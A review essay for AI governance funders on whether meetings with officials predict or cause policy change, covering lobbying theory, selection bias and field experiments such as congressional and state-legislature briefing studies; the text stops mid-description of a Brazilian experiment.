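# Does Access to Officials Predict Policy Change? The Evidence and What It Means for AI Governance Funders

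## What access, success and influence mean

AI policy organisations try to change what governments do about AI by briefing legislators' staff, drafting clauses for bills, answering public consultations and publishing research. Many depend on grants. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant seldom has a new law to look at, because laws take years and many people work on each one. It usually has a report of activities, and meetings with officials are among the easiest to count. If an organisation reports 200 meetings in a year, the funder has to decide what that number shows about whether policy changed and whether the organisation caused the change.

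Political scientists have worked on the general version of this problem for decades, mostly by studying business lobbies, trade unions and citizen groups. In *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Richter (2013) call the effectiveness of lobbying an "extraordinarily challenging question". Part of the difficulty is that people use "access", "success" and "influence" almost interchangeably, even though groups often have one without the others.

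### Access, and access to whom

Access is direct contact with an official or their staff that the official has agreed to. *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups* (Halpin and Fraussen, 2017) distinguishes it from involvement, which a group can choose for itself. Anyone can answer an online consultation or write to a legislative committee as often as they like, but a meeting requires the official's agreement. If an organisation's 200 "contacts" include 150 unanswered emails, it has had at most 50 meetings.

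Researchers often treat access as a stand-in for influence, as Halpin and Fraussen observe. They do this mostly because access leaves traces, though public registers of meetings have gaps. In *More equal than others*, Weiler, Eichenberger and colleagues (2018) defend the practice for that reason, but grant that for most groups access is necessary but not sufficient for influence. They also found that access comes in two steps. Swiss policymakers did not discriminate between economic groups and citizen groups when deciding whether to grant any access, but they then gave the economic groups more of it. Some access granted at the first step may be pro forma, and a count of "offices briefed" measures only that step.

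The official's job matters as well. In the United States, each of the 535 voting members of Congress has their own staff, and an outside organisation will usually meet the staff rather than the member. Bills go to committees, which hold hearings, rewrite the text and let most bills die. De Figueiredo and Richter report broad agreement that lobbyists seek out bill sponsors, party leaders and members of the committees that matter for the issue. Other members might cosponsor a bill, which means adding their name in support, but they cannot bring it to a vote.

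Congress leaves much of the detail of its laws to federal agencies. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule. Agencies have a legal duty to respond to the comments, so a written submission in the United States gets some consideration even without a meeting.

Logeart (2024) points out in *Does Access Mean Success?* that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has no such duty. The Commission proposes major laws, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU then vote on, and it adopts many detailed regulations itself. For those regulations, it publishes a draft that its own hierarchy has already approved, takes comments for four weeks, and adopts a final text. Directors-General, the most senior civil servants, run the policy departments. The Commissioners are politicians nominated by the member states, and each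 has a cabinet of close political advisers. Albareda, Van Acoleyen and Coen treat these advisers as a critical go-between whom researchers have neglected.

In the United Kingdom, ministers have more power over policy than backbenchers, who are members of Parliament without a government post. Ministers head departments and bring forward most of the bills that become law. Backbenchers can question ministers, sit on select committees, propose amendments and sign public statements, but a government with a majority can usually outvote them. A grant report that gives only the number of meetings would not show whether they were with backbenchers or with ministers and their advisers.

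### Success and influence

Lobbying success means that the outcome matches what the organisation asked for, whatever caused it. Measuring it requires a rule for what counts as a match. Logeart collected the comments on 482 Commission initiatives and identified the passages that changed between the draft and the adopted regulation. One of her measures counts a comment as successful if it shares a sequence of words with the changed passages. The other uses a language model, GPT-4, to decide whether a comment succeeded. The first measure gives a success rate of 29% and the second gives 13%, on the same regulations and the same roughly 8,300 comments from organisations.

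*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. In practical terms, an organisation's influence is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without that organisation.

An organization can have access, success or influence without the other two. Suppose a bill requires AI developers to report serious accidents but exempts small firms, and it passes with the exemption. A think tank had met committee staff thirty times to ask them to remove the exemption, but they changed nothing in response, so it had access alone. An association of small developers got the exemption it had requested in a press release. It had success alone, because it never met anyone and the committee chair had wanted the exemption from the start. A university lab also wanted the exemption removed but could not get a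 meeting. It published a paper showing how large firms could qualify for the exemption by setting up subsidiaries, and the drafters narrowed the wording in response. The lab had influence without access or success, because its paper changed the law but the exemption stayed.

The small developers' position is an example of what the philosopher Brian Barry called luck, "the probability of getting what you want without trying" (quoted in Lukes and Haglund, *Power and Luck*, 2005). Decisiveness, in his terms, is how much trying adds to that probability. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful. Lukes and Haglund object to how later writers used this idea. They argue that when outcomes favour the same people year after year, calling it luck hides the power that keeps the arrangement going.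 Businesses, for example, can constrain politicians just by operating as usual.

*Structural lobbying power?* (2026) provides some recent evidence of this pattern from a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. These are the leaders' own perceptions, so I would not rely heavily on them for effect sizes.

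Both sides of the dispute over the word accept that an organisation can get the policy it wants without doing anything a grant paid for, and that point matters more to a funder than the dispute itself.

### From a request to a working policy

Several steps lie between asking for a meeting and changing what happens in practice. An official agrees to meet, and may then take a public position by cosponsoring a bill or signing a statement. Someone changes the text of a bill or rule, a legislature or agency adopts it, and civil servants implement it. A campaign can stall at any of these steps, and progress at one is weak evidence of progress at the next. For example, a legislator can easily cosponsor a bill that they know will never reach a vote.

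Researchers measure different links in this chain. Weiler and colleagues studied who gains access. Logeart relates meetings to changes in the text. *The Question of Interest Group Influence* (Dür and De Bièvre, 2008) accepts as the outcome either a public authority's official position or the actual implementation. A group could do well on one and badly on the other. Two studies of whether lobbying works may therefore reach different conclusions and both be correct.

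The chain also starts earlier than most records of it. In Dür's example, interest groups may settle an EU directive's contents with the Commission before the proposal comes out, and then have no reason to lobby. A researcher who watches the directive pass sees hardly any lobbying and concludes that the groups had no effect. Some of our organisation's 200 meetings may likewise concern a bill that nobody has written yet.

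### Predicting, causing and telling apart

A funder looking at a meeting count could be asking whether access predicts the outcome, whether it causes the outcome, or whether it distinguishes strong organisations from weak ones.

Prediction requires the least, because it needs only a dependable association. The statistician Galit Shmueli shows in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that a model that is wrong about causes can sometimes predict better than the correct one. De Figueiredo and Richter cite research finding that lobbying spending in 38 American states rises by 19% in budget periods. Someone who saw only the lobbying figures could make a fair guess at when a budget was due, even though lobbying does not cause budgets.

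Even if each meeting slightly raises the odds of policy change, the number of meetings might still be useless for choosing between grantees. Halpin and Fraussen expect an organisation's resources to affect its access indirectly, by paying for the expertise that officials want. A funder who ranks organisations by meetings may therefore be ranking them by budget, and partly by the size of its own last grant. If an organisation reports 200 meetings, how much that should change a funder's opinion of it depends on how many a weaker organisation would have reported.

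### What would have happened anyway

Animal Ask, which does research to guide animal advocacy campaigns, splits the success of a policy into the base rate, which is how often similar policies succeed with no extra effort, and the part that lobbying added. Measuring the added part requires knowing what would have happened had the organisation not acted (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe directly. Animal Ask searched the academic literature for estimates of the added part and found only one study that isolated it, on one policy issue in one setting. It advises against using published success rates in models of a campaign's impact.

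Logeart cleverly avoids part of the problem by using the Commission's drafts. Since the hierarchy has already approved the draft, she treats it as the text the Commission would have adopted without the comments. This works well for measuring the influence of comments but less well for meetings, because an organisation that talked to the Commission before the draft appeared may have shaped the draft itself, and that influence would not show up as a change.

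Selection is another problem, because organisations that get meetings already differ from those that do not. In Logeart's data, organisations with access wrote longer comments, more often wrote in English, French or German, and more often came from inside the EU. Longer comments also succeeded more often. A raw comparison would mix the effect of meetings with the effect of better-prepared submissions, so she compares comments that are similar in these respects. This method can only balance differences that a researcher has measured, and some, such as a reputation for good judgement, are hard to measure.

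Organisations have some choice over when they lobby and whom they approach. Animal Ask notes that they lobby more readily when they expect to win, and de Figueiredo and Richter find that lobbyists approach allies and undecided legislators but not staunch opponents. A long list of friendly meetings can therefore mean that the organisation chose to meet people who already agreed with it.

Causation can also run backwards. A minister who has already decided to set up an AI testing body will invite people who want one, for help with the details and for public support. Because the meetings come before the policy, they can appear to have caused it. Logeart recounts that the Commission, in search of legitimacy, even supported the creation of several business associations in the 1960s. *Does Access Lead to Influence?*, a conference paper on EU interest groups, raises another possibility, that officials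 grant both access and influence to groups they perceive as powerful, in which case access would accompany influence without causing it.

Some errors understate an organisation's influence. Dür points out that a group that loses may have prevented a worse outcome if its opponents were lobbying hard. Funders who look only for wins will miss this, though grantees will be tempted to claim it after every loss.

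### Blocking a change and winning one

The status quo, the policy already in force, has large advantages. Officials have little attention to spare, gatekeepers often have a stake in existing policy, and opponents of a change only need to raise doubts about its costs. A new law also has to get through every stage, so opponents can block it by stopping it at any one of them.

Defenders of the status quo therefore win often, but Animal Ask suggests that they may be no better at lobbying than their opponents. If a policy was going to survive anyway, a small amount of lobbying in its defence will appear to have a very high success rate even though it made no difference.

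In one hard-to-judge case that Dür discusses, the Oil Companies International Maritime Forum opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution, and the EU did not set one up. The original case study judged the Forum not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replies that a group which achieves its aims should count as highly influential. This reply seems too quick. The Forum succeeded, but its influence depends on whether the EU would have created the fund if the Forum had not opposed it.

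An AI policy organisation may push for a reporting law one year and defend it against repeal the next. If it holds 200 meetings each year and gets its way both times, then to judge its influence the funder still needs to know how often such bills pass and how often such repeal attempts fail.

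## Theories of why officials grant meetings and what follows from them

What those 200 meetings could have changed depends partly on why officials agreed to them. An official might have wanted something from the organisation, needed information it had, or hoped for help with work already under way. Officials also have to turn many people away. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) groups the formal models of lobbying in roughly this way. These models are simplified mathematical accounts of what people with given goals and information would do. They differ on whether meetings cause policy change, and in one of them access predicts success without contributing to it.

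### Exchange

In an exchange model, an organisation gives an official something of value, usually campaign money, in return for a policy. *Informational Lobbying and Competition for Access* (Cotton, 2007) describes an influential version in which each group commits to a schedule of payments, one for each policy the politician might choose. The politician then weighs the payments against whatever else they care about. The meeting matters only as the place where they make the deal. Meetings should go together with favourable policy, but only because the payments lead to both, and an organisation with nothing to trade should get neither.

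No court will enforce a deal that trades donations for votes, so a legislator could take the money and vote the other way. Some theorists answer that both sides deal with each other repeatedly and need to protect their reputations. Others suggest that groups pay partly before the vote and partly after it. Another difficulty is that the sums are so small. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) discusses a careful study of farm groups' donations around two American farm bills, which put the price of a vote at $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Hall and Deardorff remark that legislators were practically giving their votes away.

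Awad, Judd and Riquelme (2025), in *Learning by lobbying*, add that a group may not know whether a politician is an ally. In their model, the group offers packages of policy changes and political support and learns from the politician's response. Even allies have a reason to act more hostile than they are, because they may get better terms later. Groups make a wider range of offers to newcomers than to veterans. A year of meetings with new legislators might therefore mostly teach a group about them, and any effect on policy would come later.

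A weak link between money and votes in the same year would not refute the exchange account, since existing policy may already reflect past power. The account has more trouble explaining why groups with nothing to trade get access. Hall and Deardorff point to think tanks and public interest groups such as the Cato Institute and the Center for Science in the Public Interest. Few such groups have a committee that donates to campaigns, and many have no mass membership to mobilise, yet legislators' offices regularly call them to testify. If the information they provide counts as their side of a trade, then almost any meeting is an exchange and the account is almost impossible to disprove.

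### Persuasion

In persuasion models, an organisation knows something the official does not. The official knows that the organisation wants a particular outcome, and so has reason to doubt what it says.

Suppose the right strictness for an AI reporting rule could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The organisation knows the right level, but always wants the rule 10 points stricter than the official would. If the official believed exact figures, the organisation would add 10 to each of them, so exact figures are not credible. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that in such cases the informed side can credibly report only a range. Here the organisation can report whether the right level is below or above 30, and the official sets the rule at the middle of the reported range, either 15 or 65. When the right level is exactly 30, the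 organisation wants 40, which is equally far from both. It prefers 15 when the right level is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

If the organisation wanted 25 points more than the official, nothing it said would be credible. Sobel and Crawford show more generally that messages carry more information when the two sides want similar things. So even officials who are looking for facts have a reason to listen to allies.

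The official may also be able to check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts unverifiable talk with models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, an official who knows that an organisation has studied a question can treat its silence as a sign that the findings don't help its case.

Spending can also make a claim credible. De Figueiredo and Cameron (2019), in *Endogenous Cost Lobbying*, test a model in which a group shows how strong its case is by how much it visibly spends on lobbying, because a group with a weaker case would not find it worthwhile to spend as much. The further a group's preferences are from the legislature's, the more it has to spend to be believed.

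One study examined firms and unions that lobbied in more than one of twelve American states. When a state's government switched from full control by the friendlier party to full control by the other, these groups spent 30% more on lobbying by one estimation method and 73% more by another. They therefore lobbied most where the government was least sympathetic, so a raw comparison could show more lobbying alongside less success.

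In their basic model, the legislature ends up with the policy it would have chosen if it had known the facts itself. The group's information makes the policy fit the facts better, but on average it does not move the policy closer to what the group wants.

Lobbyists often meet with legislators who are already allies. If lobbying works by persuasion, one would expect them to spend their time on undecided legislators instead. De Figueiredo and Richter describe one explanation, which is that lobbyists are countering the other side's attempts to win those allies over. Hall and Deardorff object that this explains meetings with wavering allies but not with the firmest ones.

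Another explanation is that allies pass the message on. *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (Schnakenberg 2017) shows that when groups must spend resources to get access, they prefer to inform allies who can then persuade less sympathetic colleagues. *Persuasive Lobbying with Allied Legislators* (Awad 2020) finds that informing allies can help a group even when it can meet any legislator, because colleagues may trust a legislator's endorsement more than the group's own claims.

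*Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) models how much such a meeting is worth. To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a reform's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The deciding legislator and the chair who schedules the vote will each support it only if its quality is at least 70. If the organisation publishes its evidence, the reform passes 30% of the time.

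Suppose the organisation instead shows the evidence privately to an ally who needs only 50. She endorses the reform whenever its quality is at least 50. Her colleagues infer that the reforms she endorses have an average quality of 75, so they vote for the reform when she endorses it. It passes half the time, 20 percentage points more often than if the organisation had published the evidence. If she needed only 30, her colleagues would infer an average of 65 and vote no, so meeting her privately would add nothing.

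In this version of the persuasion theory, the value of a meeting rises with the legislator's sympathy up to a point and then drops to zero. Two findings would count against the theory. The first is that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators whose support is too predictable to convince anyone. The second is that neither the officials they meet nor those officials' colleagues change their beliefs afterwards.

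### Legislative subsidy

Hall and Deardorff start from the observation that lobbyists prefer to lobby their firmest allies. A 1963 study of American trade policy had found that lobbyists mostly lobbied their strong supporters and acted as "service bureaus" for them, and it concluded that lobbyists had little influence. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists influence policy by providing this service.

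One theory is that lobbyists help legislators pursue goals they already share. Affecting a policy takes work, such as drafting amendments, negotiating and winning over colleagues. Legislators have limited time and staff for this, and they care about several issues, some more than others. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues, so they can supply analysis, draft text and political intelligence with little effort from the legislator. Under this theory, the help lets legislators do more on an issue without changing their views.

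When a lobbyist helps an office with one issue, the office can move some of its own time to others. Suppose a lobbyist does ten hours of AI work for an office. In Hall and Deardorff's model, the office keeps dividing total effort, including the lobbyist's hours, among issues in the same proportions as before. If 5% goes to AI, the office moves nine and a half hours of its own time elsewhere, and total work on AI rises by only half an hour. If 40% goes to AI, the total rises by four hours. The lobbyist therefore adds more AI work by helping a strong ally, which already devotes more of its effort to the issue.

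Hall and Deardorff think that lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, because the office has to put in its own staff time to use the help. For an office of ordinary productivity, a little help of this kind adds

s + σ(1 − s)

hours of work on the issue for each hour the lobbyist gives. Here s is the share of effort the office already devotes to the issue, and σ measures how readily the legislator gives up progress on other issues for progress on this one. If σ is 0.5, ten hours of help add 5.25 hours of AI work in the 5% office and 7 in the 40% office. If σ is 1, they add ten in both, and if σ is higher the weaker ally becomes the better choice. Their prediction that lobbyists will favour their strongest allies is therefore less secure than it looks, since it depends on a quantity that nobody can easily observe.

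The model also implies that lobbyists will favour productive offices, such as those of committee leaders, because an hour of help achieves more there. It predicts that groups without money or voters will still get access, and that officials will often request meetings themselves. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019) extends this last point by modelling how policymakers sometimes induce lobbies to provide the help.

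Hall and Deardorff allow for an exception to the claim that lobbying does not change legislators' minds. They expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's position when the legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. They think these three conditions seldom occur together.

Over time, help with legislative work might also affect which positions politicians take. *The Polarization Effect of Monopsonistic Lobbying* (2025) models lobbying as a market in which wealthy interests pay for legislators' effort. In its main example, the two politicians take positions a quarter and three quarters of the way along the policy line, whereas standard theory would put both at the middle voter's position. Lobbying may therefore be part of the reason a legislator already agrees with a group.

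The most direct evidence against the subsidy account would be a finding that lobbyists' help did not increase the work friendly legislators did on an issue. Frequent lobbying of undecided legislators when no close vote was coming would also count against it. De Figueiredo and Richter list undecided legislators among lobbyists' usual targets. This is some evidence against the pure version of the account, but its strength depends largely on how many of those contacts came before close votes.

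### Screening

Screening models describe how an official chooses whom to see. Cotton assumes that groups have evidence an official can check, and that the official decides who gets a hearing but does not have time for everyone. Groups offer contributions, and the largest contributors get to present their evidence. The official then chooses the policy that seems best.

A group with strong evidence gains more from a hearing, so it offers a larger contribution. The official can therefore judge the strength of a group's evidence from the size of its contribution, even without meeting the group. In Cotton's basic model the official judges this perfectly, so a group that narrowly misses a meeting does no worse than if it had got the meeting. Access still predicts success, because groups with better evidence get more meetings and more of the policies they want. But the official has to meet some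 of the groups, or none would have a reason to contribute.

Officials cannot reliably infer the strength of a group's evidence from its contribution when they don't know how rich the group is, because a large contribution might reflect either strong evidence or a large budget. Cotton finds that policy can then favour rich groups. In a later model, *Pay-to-Play Politics* (Cotton 2010) shows that a strategic politician gives rich groups more access but also extracts more money from them, so the extra access does not necessarily make them better off.

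The data show that interest groups give more to legislators who agree with them. Austen-Smith (1995), in *Campaign Contributions and Access*, noticed that if contributions buy access and legislators know what donors want, groups should instead give more to legislators who disagree with them, presumably because allies would listen anyway. He therefore proposed that legislators are unsure what donors want, and that a contribution can signal that the donor shares the legislator's aims. Cotton considers this uncertainty unrealistic. He also objects that in Austen-Smith's model the conversation itself conveys no information, because every group would claim that the facts were on its side.

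Contributions seem to help people get meetings. An experiment described by the Scholars Strategy Network found that donors get a hearing more readily than ordinary constituents. Officials can screen organisations that make no contributions on other grounds. Groll and Ellis model officials who grant access through long-running relationships, in return for a mix of money and information. A think tank might get its next meeting because its earlier briefings proved accurate. Its meeting count would then partly reflect its reputation, which could help it even with officials it never meets.

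Evidence that officials meet just as readily with groups that have no money, expertise or track record would count against screening. A more specific test of Cotton's basic model would compare two groups with equally good evidence and similar contributions, where a scheduling accident kept one of them from getting a meeting. If that group did much worse, the meeting itself must have mattered.

### An organisation that meets only its allies

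A hypothetical legislature of 100 members will vote on an AI bill that needs 51 votes to pass. Before any meetings, 40 members are sympathetic and 60 are not. Of the sympathetic members, 90% will vote yes whatever happens. An organisation meets 30 of the sympathetic members and nobody else.

In one version, the meetings change nothing. In the other, each of the 30 offices spends 35 hours on the bill instead of 20, a total of 450 extra hours. The offices use that time to redraft an unpopular clause and talk to colleagues, which wins over three of the unsympathetic members.

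| Members | Number | Yes votes if meetings change nothing | Yes votes if meetings raise effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, met | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Sympathetic, not met | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Unsympathetic, not met | 60 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 51 |

If the meetings change nothing, 90% of the members who had a meeting vote yes, compared with 30% of the others. A grant report could present this gap as a striking success, although the bill fails, as it would have without the organisation. If the meetings raise members' effort, the bill passes because of them, but the gap shrinks slightly, to 90% against 34%, because the three new votes come from members the organisation never met. Hall and Deardorff make the same point about statistical studies that try to explain legislators' votes by lobbying contacts. Such studies will underestimate how much lobbying matters if the help works through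 allies who persuade their colleagues.

An observer would need to know where members stood before the meetings. Among the sympathetic members, 90% vote yes with or without a meeting, which suggests the meetings did not change their votes. But this comparison gives the same result in both versions, so the observer would also need to measure members' effort, such as staff hours, amendments drafted or colleagues approached.

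As well as measuring effort after the meetings, the observer would need to know how much the offices were already doing on the bill and how much they planned to do. If the organisation picked the 30 keenest offices, they might have spent 35 hours on the bill anyway. Better still, the organisation could choose at random which of the 40 sympathetic offices to approach first, and the observer could compare the work of those offices with that of the offices still waiting.

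Even then, the extra hours might have achieved nothing. To link them to the result, the observer would need a reliable count of votes from before the campaign and evidence of why the three members switched. If they switched because of the redrafted clause, the subsidy account fits well. If they followed an ally's endorsement and the 30 offices did no extra work, the votes would be the same, but persuasion through allies would explain them better.

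## Experiments on access and lobbying

Ordinary comparisons between offices that were lobbied and offices that weren't are misleading in large part because organisations choose whom to meet. If an organisation instead picks offices at random, those it contacts differ from the rest only by chance. If the two groups later behave differently by more than chance would explain, the contact must have caused the difference. Few such experiments exist, and most cover only one or two of the steps between requesting a meeting and changing policy.

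Some officials picked for a meeting will decline it. Excluding them would reintroduce selection bias, because the busiest and most hostile offices would drop out of one group but stay in the other. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone they picked for contact with everyone they did not, whether or not the meeting took place. The difference in outcomes is the effect of trying to reach an official, called the intent-to-treat effect. When many officials decline, it is usually much smaller than the effect of an actual meeting.

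### Getting the meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group. In the summer of 2013, the group wanted cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to meet about a dozen CREDO members from their districts. These CREDO members had all donated to political campaigns, but Kalla and Broockman had the group tell only some of the offices. They sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones and randomly picked one from each set. Those 64 offices got an email about meeting "local campaign donors", and the other 127 got the same email with "local constituents" instead.

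The donor label made little difference to whether an office agreed to meet. About 48% of the offices that knew about the donations agreed, compared with 43% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the label did affect who came to the meeting. Donors met a senior official, meaning the member of Congress or one of the top staff, in 12 of 64 offices (18.8%), compared with 7 of 127 offices (5.5%) for constituents. If the label had no effect, a gap that large would occur in about 1 in 200 such experiments. The ratio of more than three to one is less certain than the existence of the gap, because it is based on only 19 meetings.

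The donor label barely increased the number of offices CREDO Action briefed. It did lead to meetings with more senior people, an advantage that a count of meetings leaves out.

Kalla and Broockman could not tell why the label worked. Staff may have hoped for money, or they may have taken a donation as a sign of expertise or strong feeling, as some screening models assume. The experiment also provides very little evidence about influence, because only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study. They did so at equal rates in the two groups, and several were from offices that never answered the request.

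*More than Mere Access* (Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, 2022) seems at first to contradict this result. The researchers described a made-up request to 436 congressional staffers and varied who was making it, what that person wanted and what evidence they offered. Staffers were no more likely to grant a meeting to a donor or a lobbyist than to a constituent.

Staffers answering a survey may say what sounds proper, and few would want to admit that money helps people get meetings. But the two findings may also be compatible. The survey asked about taking a meeting at all, and Kalla and Broockman also found little difference on that point. An office might agree to meet both groups but send a junior staffer to meet constituents and the chief of staff to meet donors.

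Staffers' answers about what they would do with the information varied more. They said they were more willing to use it, and to recommend that their boss act on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology, and this was especially true of the strongest partisans. Staffers also thought that information from such think tanks reflected what constituents believed. These answers were about an imaginary request, so they may not show how staffers treat real briefings.

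### From a briefing to a public position

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, tested real briefings in the legislature of a Southern American state. In an interview in Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer recalls offering to work as an unpaid intern for the legislature's veterans' caucus, an informal group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. The caucus accepted the offer.

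Zelizer briefed 76 legislators on four bills each, chosen at random from 16 pending bills on veterans. Each legislator got about 15 minutes of discussion and a one-page report on each bill. One bill would have kept student officers from running out of scholarship money because of their extra military classes. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had discussed and 8.1% of the bills they had not. Every legislator heard about some bills and not others, so this gap of about five percentage points cannot come from briefing friendlier legislators. It amounts to about one more cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill.

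One of the sixteen bills contained a serious drafting error. Legislators who heard about it were less likely to cosponsor it and less likely to vote for it, by about 16 percentage points in each case. This is weak evidence because it comes from one bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards. But it shows why average support can be a poor measure of whether legislators listened, because an honest briefing on a bad bill should lower support.

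*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) repeated the test in the same chamber the following year, with a second messenger. It included 81 of the 99 members of the lower house and randomly assigned 29 to the caucus staffer, 24 to a citizen advocate and the other 28 to nobody. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who had interviewed state legislators on a public access television show. Both messengers gave the same information, again on four of sixteen bills per legislator. The staffer met 25 of the 29 assigned legislators and the advocate met 22 of 24, so the intent-to-treat effects here should be close to the effects of actually meeting.

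Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a Northern state, each with 196 to 210 legislators from both houses. In each, lobbyists for colleges sent written material to randomly chosen legislators. The raw results of all four experiments were as follows.

| Messenger and method | Public act of support | Rate without briefing | Rate with briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, in person (2016) | Cosponsoring a veterans bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
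| Caucus staffer, in person (2016) | Cosponsoring a veterans bill | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| College's own lobbyist, email (2016) | Tweeting support for a budget item | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College's own lobbyist, email and post (2017) | Tweeting support for a budget item | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Trade association president, email (2018) | Tweeting support for student aid | 0% | 0% |

The staffer appears to have raised support by 10.4 percentage points, but the adjusted estimate is only 4.0 points. The estimates differ because random assignment happened to give the staffer a disproportionate share of two bills that many legislators were cosponsoring anyway.

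This can mislead. Suppose half of all legislators will cosponsor one popular bill and a tenth will cosponsor each of the other fifteen, whoever briefs them. If a quarter of the staffer's briefings are about the popular bill, legislators will cosponsor the bill they were briefed on 20% of the time. Without any briefings, they will cosponsor an average of 12.5% of the sixteen bills. The briefings will seem to raise cosponsorship by 7.5 percentage points even though they had no effect. Camp and colleagues avoid this error by comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators on the same bill.

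The adjusted estimate for the staffer has a standard error of 3.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +10. The estimate for the advocate is −1.2, with an interval of about −5 to +3. The two messengers differ by about five points, and a rough calculation suggests that this difference could also be due to chance.

Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff have more credibility than outside advocates. This is plausible, but the 2016 experiment alone can't establish it. The better evidence that a staffer's briefing works comes from 2015, when Zelizer briefed far more legislators, but nobody tested an advocate that year. The staffer in the 2016 experiment also seems to have been Zelizer, who coauthored the study. Zelizer told Grossmann about personally giving the 2015 briefings and returning in 2016, and Camp and colleagues write that the same staffer took part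 in both years. Any difference between the messengers could therefore reflect skill or enthusiasm as well as a position inside the legislature.

The three experiments in the Northern state are weaker evidence about meetings because they used email, which legislators don't have to agree to receive. In 2016 and 2017 the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent only some of them the research report, so those two experiments measure the effect of adding a report to a request. In 2018 the comparison group got no message, but legislators had been hearing from dozens of colleges about student aid at an event organised by the same trade association.

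The percentages are also based on very few tweets. In 2016, legislators with the report posted three and legislators without it posted six. Camp and colleagues checked whether repeated contact helped and found that legislators who had the report in both years supported the items half as often as legislators who never had it, but this compares one tweet with two.

### Restaurants, phone calls and voters

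The setting of a meeting may matter as well as the messenger. In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) worked with a lobbying firm and randomly split all members of the California legislature into three groups. The firm's lobbyist asked one group to meet in their offices and another to meet in a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. In both settings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or their staffer to support the same state policy and to post that support on social media.

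Legislators in the restaurant group posted support more often than those in either other group. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*, an article the researchers wrote for the political science site Good Authority, reports a gap of more than 25 percentage points. Camp and colleagues cite an effect of 12 points from the same study. The study covered 120 California legislators, with a third in each group, so 12 points is about five people and 25 points is about ten. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. One of the researchers is a partner at a consulting firm, so a replication by people outside the business would be valuable.

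The office meetings, which are closer to what most organisations put in a grant report, produced no such effect. The restaurant meetings worked best with legislators who had already taken positions close to the group's. This is more consistent with lobbying that gets quiet supporters to speak up than with lobbying that changes minds, although a count of supportive posts can't distinguish between the two.

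Phone calls from an interest group may have even less effect. Camp and colleagues describe a field experiment by Yan (2020), in which a call from a group's staffer made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. Yan found some evidence that calls from constituents persuaded them. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports a similar effect from an experiment Bergan ran with Rick Cole in Michigan. Legislators who received at least one call from a constituent were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support the bill, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was.

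Voters' opinions can influence legislators even when no voter contacts them. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with what their constituents wanted.

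In the Michigan and New Mexico experiments, legislators learned about their own voters. With a lobbyist's research report, they must instead trust the lobbyist on the merits of a policy, and persuasion models predict that they will discount the report if they think the lobbyist has goals different from their own. This comparison is weaker than a direct test because the experiments covered different states, bills and years. It would be worth running such a test, for instance by giving some legislators a think tank's analysis of a bill and others the same think tank's survey of their district.

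### From information to adopted policy

More cosponsors do not necessarily lead to a different law. In two further experiments by Zelizer, members of a bipartisan caucus discussed some randomly chosen bills and not others. According to PoliSciData's *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*, caucus members supported the discussed bills about twice as much as the others. Zelizer detected no change in what the bills contained or whether they passed, but the experiments included too few bills to detect one. These conversations were between colleagues, who have reputations to keep and favours to return, so an outside organisation should not expect its own meetings with lawmakers to double support.

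The Research-to-Policy Collaboration works at an earlier stage, before offices in the US Congress have written their bills. It finds out what evidence congressional staff need and connects them with researchers. Its organisers randomly assigned 96 offices to receive this support or go without it, as they report in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Offices in the programme came to value research more as a way to understand issues, and the bills they introduced used more of it. This is evidence that contact can change what goes into a bill, but the policies in those bills may have been the same, because an office can add research to support a position it already held.

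An experiment in Brazil comes closest to covering the whole chain from access to policy change. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities at its convention for mayors. They invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described the studies showing that such letters work and gave each mayor who attended a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their town was sending the letters.

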